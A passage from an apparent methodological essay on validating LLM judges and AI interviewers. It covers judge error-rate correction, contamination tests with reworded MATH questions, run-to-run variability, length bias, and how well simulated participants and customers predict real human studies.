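Once people have measured the judge's error rates, the evaluator can correct the judge's pass rate with the formula that Lee and colleagues apply to LLM judges. As with annotators, the correction can mislead if the error rates differ between interviewers. Suppose 85% of the hints from each of two interviewers, A and B, are appropriate. The judge passes 90% of the appropriate hints from each, but it wrongly passes 30% of A's bad hints and 50% of B's, because B's are better written. Overall, it passes 81% of A's hints and 84% of B's. If the evaluator corrects both figures with the error rates measured on A, the corrected rates are 85% for A and 90% for B, which increases B's false lead from 3 points to 5.

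*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that a small leftover bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied. According to its checklist, researchers should justify using one set of error rates for several models and report how much the judge's quality differs between them. For an interviewer check, this means people must label turns from every interviewer in the comparison.

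A judge's error rates can also differ between parts of the same evaluation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of correct and false passes in the estimate, and one version lets these rates vary across the data. For an LLM interviewer, it would make sense to estimate them separately for feedback and follow-up questions, and for mathematics and science, if there are enough labels.

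A judge that labels thousands of turns also adds less information than one might expect. Suppose it passes 82% of 5,000 turns. On another 200 turns, people pass 85% and the judge passes 81%, so the judge seems 4 points too strict. Adding those 4 points, which are estimated from only the 200 turns, gives an estimate of 86% for the 5,000.

If the judge and the people disagree on 24 of the 200 turns, the 95% interval for this estimate is about ±5 points, roughly the same as from the 200 human labels alone. The judge's 5,000 labels have a very small sampling error, but the 4-point correction is about as uncertain as the original human estimate. A weighted version of the correction, which relies on the judge only partly, narrows the interval to about ±4 points, as roughly 100 more human labels would. The judge in this example has a kappa of 0.58 with the people. If it disagreed with them on only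 3% of turns, the interval would shrink to about ±2.6 points even without the weighting.

An imperfect judge may be more useful for flagging bad turns than for estimating how many there are. In the same example, people would consider 58% of the flagged turns inappropriate, compared with 15% of turns picked at random. Someone looking for examples of leaks or false criticism can therefore find them almost four times as fast by reading the flagged turns. The judge still misses about a quarter of the bad turns, so the examples may not represent all the interviewer's mistakes.

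### When to collect new human labels

Li and colleagues found that small differences in a prompt's wording can change how strictly a judge grades. In one of the studies they reviewed, a model that graded medical students was lenient until the researchers told it to mark more strictly. In another, judges performed worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone who relies on a judge in healthcare track its version, watch for drift and revalidate it periodically.

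Validating the judge again doesn't always require new human labels. If only the judge has changed, the old labels are still correct descriptions of the old turns:

| What changed | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Run the new judge on the stored test turns; get new labels if the old ones helped to choose it |
| The interviewer's model or prompt | Have people label a sample of the new interviewer's turns |
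| The task, subject or language | Have people label turns from the new task, after checking that the criteria still fit |
| The interviewees | Have people label a smaller sample, or a full one if the new interviewees are much stronger or weaker |
| The criteria | Have people relabel the stored turns on the criteria that changed |

A new interviewer needs new labels because a judge that reliably catches a weak model's arithmetic errors may miss it when a stronger model gives away the key idea of a proof. A new task also needs new labels, because in *AltRA-Test* whether a model could replace a person depended mainly on the task.

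A company can also change a model without changing its name. The evaluator should record the exact version where possible and rerun the stored test turns before each large evaluation. But repeated use gradually makes the test set less reliable. If the evaluator tries ten prompts over a year and keeps the one that scores best on the same 200 turns, those turns have become part of development and are no longer an independent test.

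Ivey and colleagues found that InterviewPlayground's results were fairly stable when they ran the simulated participants on seven models. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge throughout, so this stability isn't evidence that another model could serve as the judge without a new validation.

Running the old and new judges on the full set of interviews can reduce the work of checking a replacement. If their labels differ on 150 of 5,000 turns, people can label those 150 to see which judge is right more often. They should also label a random sample of the turns where the judges agree, because both may make the same mistake.

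## Testing whether the interview measures what it should

Even if an interviewer's messages are appropriate and its grades are correct, its scores might depend on luck, the length of the interviewee's answers, or whether the interviewee has seen the questions before. Researchers have to run experiments on the scores to find out.

Chehbouni and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for construct validity, and three matter most here. Convergent validity means that a score agrees with other measures of the same ability. Discriminant validity means that the score doesn't track some other property by accident. Predictive validity means that it predicts relevant outcomes observed independently of the test.

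Most early studies of LLM judges relied on convergent evidence, usually a correlation with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings may not be valid either. They also found that several papers compared LLM judges with human raters on a well-known set of summaries, but gave the judges definitions of "fluency" and rating scales that differed from those the humans had used. These differences make the correlations hard to interpret.

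Many benchmarks come with no evidence of this kind. In *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Kim and colleagues did more than most, since they tested their interviews for the effects of memorised questions, repeated runs and answer length.

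### Models that had already seen the questions

A known-groups test compares groups whose true difference the researchers already know. Kim and colleagues created such groups by training copies of two small open models, OLMoE and Zephyr-7B. They trained some copies (the contaminated models) on the test questions and the others only on different questions. Each copy went through its training data ten times, so the contamination was probably much heavier than when a few test questions end up in a huge collection of web pages.

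Every copy then answered the original MATH questions under ordinary scoring and the interviewer's reworded versions. If rewording works, the contaminated models should lose their advantage. These are the published average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Models | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, uncontaminated | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| OLMoE, contaminated | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Zephyr, uncontaminated | 0.08 | 0.02 |
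| Zephyr, contaminated | 0.42 | 0.11 |

The averages for the contaminated models seem to leave out the copies trained on the test questions alone. Including them makes little difference, as OLMoE's averages become 0.73 and 0.11 and Zephyr's become about 0.47 and 0.11.

The result is good evidence that rewording removes most of the benefit of memorising answers. OLMoE's contaminated copies had an advantage of about 60 points on the original questions and 7 on the reworded ones. Still, every contaminated copy beat every uncontaminated copy of the same model on the reworded questions. The remaining advantage is plausible because the rewording usually replaces a number with a letter and keeps the method the same. A model that has memorised multiplying 1.5 by five in the cake question can use the same step to find 5*y*.

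The low scores of the uncontaminated models limit what the experiment can show. An interviewer that marked nearly every answer wrong, or rewordings that made most questions unsolvable, would also have brought the two groups' scores close together. Annotators rejected about one in ten of GPT-4o's rewordings. The uncontaminated Zephyr copies lost most of their already small score when the questions changed, although they had not memorised the original answers. The reworded questions may therefore be harder, or the interviewer may grade them more strictly.

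A more convincing experiment would use a model that can solve about half of the questions without having trained on them. If training on the test raised its score to 90% and rewording the questions brought it back to 50%, while an uncontaminated copy scored 50% on both versions, the interview would have removed the gain from memorisation without lowering the rest of the score.

Kim and colleagues' results on the science questions in DepthQA come closer to this. The uncontaminated copy of OLMoE scored 0.70 on the original questions and 0.71 on the new ones. The three contaminated copies averaged 0.95 on the original questions and 0.74 on the new ones, so their advantage shrank from 25 points to 3 without any sign that the new questions were harder. However, the comparison relies on only one uncontaminated copy. Zephyr's results add little because training on the test had raised its score by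 only about 2 points.

The experiment also doesn't explain why other models score lower in interviews. GPT-4o fell from 55.3% under ordinary scoring on MATH to 44.4% at its first attempt in the interview, and GPT-3.5 fell from 16.2% to 8.2%. Memorised questions could be one reason. Another could be that the interviewer also grades the working, and in 3% of the test questions GPT-3.5 reached the right answer but made an error in its working.

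On MATH, the six interviewees answered between 82% and 99% of follow-up questions correctly after solving the seed question, but only 7% to 56% after failing it. One would expect this gap if both parts of the interview measured understanding. But the interviewer asks successful interviewees to explain their own solutions, and asks unsuccessful ones about whatever they got wrong, which is probably harder. A fairer test would give both groups the same follow-up question and have someone grade the answers without knowing who had solved the seed question.

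### Running the same interviews again

A score that changes a lot from one run to the next can't be a precise measure of anything. Kim and colleagues repeated their interviews five times in each setting, with GPT-4o as the interviewer and GPT-3.5 and two Llama models as interviewees. They tried two values of the interviewer's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. These are the standard deviations of the scores between runs, in percentage points:

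| Questions | Attempt 1 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepthQA | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| All MATH | 3.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Easy MATH (levels 1–2) | 11.2 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Hard MATH (levels 3–5) | 5.3 | 12.8 | 13.3 |

With each attempt, the scores became steadier on DepthQA but less steady on hard mathematics problems. Kim and colleagues attribute the growing instability to low initial accuracy and occasional correct answers after feedback, and conclude that the method is robust in most cases. That conclusion is generous, because their main MATH sample is spread evenly over five difficulty levels, three of which count as hard. Evaluators also need hard problems to tell strong models apart.

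The improvement on DepthQA is less impressive than it looks, because five of the six interviewees in the main experiment had reached at least 95.8% by the third attempt, and scores that close to the maximum can't vary much. On hard problems, by contrast, if nearly every first answer is wrong, every run starts with a score near zero, and scores have more room to vary once some hints start to work.

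The size of the variation is harder to explain. With 500 questions, and chance affecting each answer independently, the standard deviation between runs would be at most 2.2 points. A figure of 7 points suggests that the repeated runs used far fewer questions, or that something in each run moved many answers in the same direction. Kim and colleagues don't give the number of questions in their description of these runs.

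If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 12.8 points, the difference between two models' scores after one run each has a standard deviation of about 18. Averaging five runs for each model would reduce that to 8 points, which is still too much to detect a modest difference. In the main results, Llama-3.1-8B was ahead of GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Math at the first attempt on MATH and behind both at the third, by less than 5 points. That might mean it makes poor use of feedback, but an evaluator should repeat the interviews before drawing that conclusion.

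### Answer length and other irrelevant influences

Kim and colleagues tested whether interviews reduce LLM judges' bias towards long answers. On DepthQA, the correlation between answer length and score was 0.371 under ordinary scoring, so length could account for about 14% of the variation in scores. The correlation weakened as the interviews went on and was no longer statistically significant.

This is consistent with a smaller bias, but it could have other causes. Correlations usually shrink when scores cluster near the maximum, as they do on DepthQA. The interviewer's feedback may also make answers more similar in length, because its prompt for science questions includes an instruction to treat answers that lack depth as incomplete. In one published interview, it asked Llama-3.1-70B to elaborate on several points, received a much longer answer, and then asked for less redundancy.

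All the answers came from only six models, which also makes the first correlation hard to interpret. A single weak model that tends to write short answers can produce a correlation between length and score even when length has no effect on the grades. Thousands of answers from the same six models wouldn't solve this. A direct test would pad half of a set of stored answers without changing their content and check whether the interviewer's grades change.

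Kim and colleagues also tested for self-enhancement bias by having three models interview themselves and each other. On MATH, Llama-3.1-70B gave itself slightly higher scores than the other interviewers gave it, but this didn't change the ranking. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B scored themselves slightly lower than the other interviewers did. On follow-up questions, Llama-3.1-70B gave other models higher scores too, so it may simply have asked easier questions.

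Some irrelevant influences come from how an error is defined, so a better grader won't remove them. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that assessed language models working together. It was supposed to count false claims, but it counted any statement incompatible with the facts, even when a model was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the problem when their labels were scored the same way. The extra errors were more common under one of the conditions being compared, which biased the comparison.

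An interviewer could make a similar mistake with an interviewee that writes, "One might think the answer is 4*y*, but that miscounts the cakes." If the interviewer treats every mention of 4*y* as an error, it will penalise models that discuss wrong approaches before rejecting them.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that researchers can estimate an ability better by combining many imperfect benchmarks in a formal measurement model. Combining benchmarks should help with errors that differ from test to test, such as a few faulty reference solutions. It helps much less if GPT-4o conducts every interview and leaks answers in each, because errors that all the tests share don't average out.

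### Comparing simulated studies with real ones

Ivey and colleagues ran 15 studies with real people to test whether InterviewPlayground's simulated studies predict how AI interviewers perform in real interviews. Five AI interviewers from earlier research, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, each interviewed 30 people on each of three topics, for a total of 450 participants. The topics were weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of generative AI at work. Participants spoke their answers for up to 30 minutes, then rated their comfort and overall experience. The same five interviewers also questioned simulated participants on the same topics.

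For each of 12 measures, Ivey and colleagues plotted the 15 simulated results against the 15 real ones and calculated the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line. The correlations averaged 0.86. Few simulated evaluations have been compared so thoroughly with real conversations, and the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to find weak interviewers before recruiting participants.

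The average combines measures of very different kinds, however. In the table below, the column for Gemini 3.1 Pro has the main results. The other column comes from a rerun in which Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, played the participants:

| Measures | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.5 0.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer's behaviour (5 measures) | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Content of participants' answers (3) | 0.86 | 0.34 |
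| Number of turns and length of answers (2) | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Comfort and overall experience (2) | 0.64 | 0.44 |

Replacing the simulated participants with much cruder ones hardly affected some measures of the interviewer's behaviour. The correlation for leading questions was 0.98 with Gemini and 0.93 with the small model. An interviewer that tends to ask leading questions will probably ask them no matter who answers, so a high correlation here is weak evidence that the simulated people are realistic. The content of the answers depends much more on the participants, and the small model's correlation for the amount of relevant material was only 0.09.

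The same LLM judge scored the real and simulated transcripts on eight of the measures. If it wrongly scores a stock phrase such as "thanks for sharing that" as real support, it will do so in both sets of transcripts, which can raise the correlation between them. Ivey and colleagues had compared the judge with experts on most of these measures, but its remaining errors could still raise the correlation.

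The real studies used participants' own reports only for comfort and overall experience, and these two measures had the lowest correlations. The correlation was 0.60 for comfort (95% interval 0.13 to 0.85) and 0.67 for overall experience (95% interval 0.25 to 0.88). The simulated studies also underestimated both ratings. Simulated comfort scores may therefore help to compare interviewers, but they shouldn't be read as forecasts of the ratings people would give.

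Even these wide intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 15 studies as independent when there were only five interviewers, each appearing three times. If the studies carried no more information than five independent ones, a correlation of 0.95 would have an interval from about 0.4 to almost 1. The correlation also varied erratically with the choice of simulator. For comfort, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.96 across seven models, and the highest value came from one of the smallest, Qwen 3.5 4B. With so few points, this could easily be luck, so it isn't a good reason for an evaluator to choose that model.

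The simulated studies also relied partly on the human data. Ivey and colleagues finished the design before comparing it with that data, but they then set the mix of traits in the simulated groups, such as talkativeness and willingness to share private matters, based on the real participants. This couldn't favour one interviewer over another, because all five interviewers on a topic met the same simulated group, but it could have helped the simulations reproduce differences between topics. A stricter test would use new interviewers and a new topic, with the simulated group fixed before anyone recruits participants.

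### What participants told the survey

Ivey and colleagues also read the lowest-rated transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. In both the real and simulated studies, the most common failure was that the interviewer kept asking similar or identical questions when it didn't get a sufficient answer. InterviewGPT, one of the five interviewers, was especially prone to this. One person told it, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question," and a simulated participant made a similar complaint after the fifth time.

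Annotators who label single turns could easily miss this repetition. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) similarly notes that simulated customers' faults are easier to detect in whole conversations than in single turns. But a strange conversation may be the other party's fault, so the paper also tests single turns in the context of real conversations.

Discomfort was harder to detect. People reluctant to share private information disliked detailed questions about subjects such as discrimination, but they often reported this through an on-screen button or in the survey afterwards instead of telling the interviewer. Simulated participants tended to object openly, with replies such as "I don't really want to get into it." The interviewer moved on after such replies, but it often kept probing people who had not voiced their discomfort.

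Labelling can't recover a reaction that isn't in the transcript, and realistic wording doesn't guarantee a realistic reaction. In a separate check, three experts rated the realism of excerpts from simulated participants at 3.51 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.34 for excerpts from people, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Replacing the other side of the conversation

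Researchers can test whether a model is a fair substitute for a person in an evaluation by changing only who talks to the system. Several groups have done this with simulated users.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models that played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. GPT-5.2 was always the customer-service agent. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more cooperative and volunteered more information. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. An interviewer that gives unusually clear hints could make an interviewee look better in the same way.

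The choice of simulator also affects scores. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent succeeded in 67.0% of 115 shopping tasks when one version of Claude Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when a newer version did. A change of interviewer could shift an interviewee's score by a similar amount, so a ranking shouldn't mix scores from different interviewers.

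They also had people in four countries attempt 18 of the tasks, three at each of six success rates the agent had reached with simulated customers (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time on average, close to the 50% in simulation. But at individual levels, the simulated rates were sometimes far too low or too high. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those with a simulated rate of 60%. The typical error across the six levels was about 15 points. Part of this error comes from how the tasks were chosen, since a task that fails five times in a row would probably succeed sometimes in further simulated runs.

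The errors also differed between groups of users, averaging 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulation that is a tolerable substitute for one group can therefore be a poor one for another.

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, come closer to testing whether human and simulated conversations rank models in the same way. They collected 909 conversations in which people asked nine models for help with mathematics problems or with writing a document, and then had GPT-4o play the person. They compared people's ratings of the nine models with GPT-4o's ratings of the simulated conversations. The Spearman correlation was 0.77 for mathematics and 0.70 for writing when GPT-4o had a description of the person it was playing, and 0.61 and 0.55 when it did not.

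Those descriptions came from the same human conversations that the simulator was meant to match, and the best results come from choosing among ten versions of the simulator. The correlations are also based on 27 points per task, because each model appears at three difficulty levels or with three document types. They may therefore be somewhat lower with new people. However, GPT-4o's ratings of the human mathematics conversations correlated with people's ratings at only 0.83, so much of the disagreement seems to come from the rating rather than the simulation.

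Human conversations are an imperfect standard too. In about a third of the 34 cases where two people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same model, only one of them got the right answer. A human ranking of models therefore needs many conversations per model to be reliable.

In Dou and colleagues' study the simulated person asks for help, whereas an interviewer tests and corrects. An equivalent experiment for Kim and colleagues' method, which they didn't run, would have people and GPT-4o interview the same models using the same seed questions, reference solutions and rules about hints. If the models rank similarly at the third attempt with either interviewer, GPT-4o's hints probably don't favour particular models more than a person's would. The experiment needn't cover the whole benchmark, since Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set with easy and hard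 tasks from every domain and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

### Outcomes outside the interview

Agreement with human interviewers would still be only convergent evidence, since people may make the same mistakes as an LLM interviewer. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes a study by Bergerhoff and colleagues in which GPT-4's scores for 21 students correlated at 0.92 with an assistant professor's. Because the sample is small, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.81 to 0.97. If the professor graded the answers that the automated examiner had elicited, the study tests GPT-4's grading but not its questions.

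A large hiring experiment by Jabarian and Henkel measured outcomes that can't be seen in a transcript. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the main comparison covers 53,660 job applications, randomly assigned to an AI or human interviewer. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better retention over the first months. The retention result is more persuasive than the increase in offers, which could simply mean that the AI made candidates look good. Human recruiters evaluated the candidates and made the decisions in both groups, so the experiment is good evidence that an AI can gather useful information in an interview. It doesn't test whether the AI's own scores would have predicted who stayed.

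For interviews with language models, a suitable outcome might be how often people solve new problems with each model's help. The evaluator should compare how well Score@1 and Score@3 predict that outcome. If Score@3 predicts it no better, the hints add nothing for that purpose, however appropriate they are, and Score@1 takes fewer resources to measure.

Such a study needs more than the six models Kim and colleagues interviewed. With six models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.98, while with 30 the interval would be roughly 0.62 to 0.90.

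The outcome needs checking as well. At the end of each task in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, an automatic check compared the shop's or airline's database with the expected result. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. An interview score could therefore predict the automatic result perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether customers got what they wanted.
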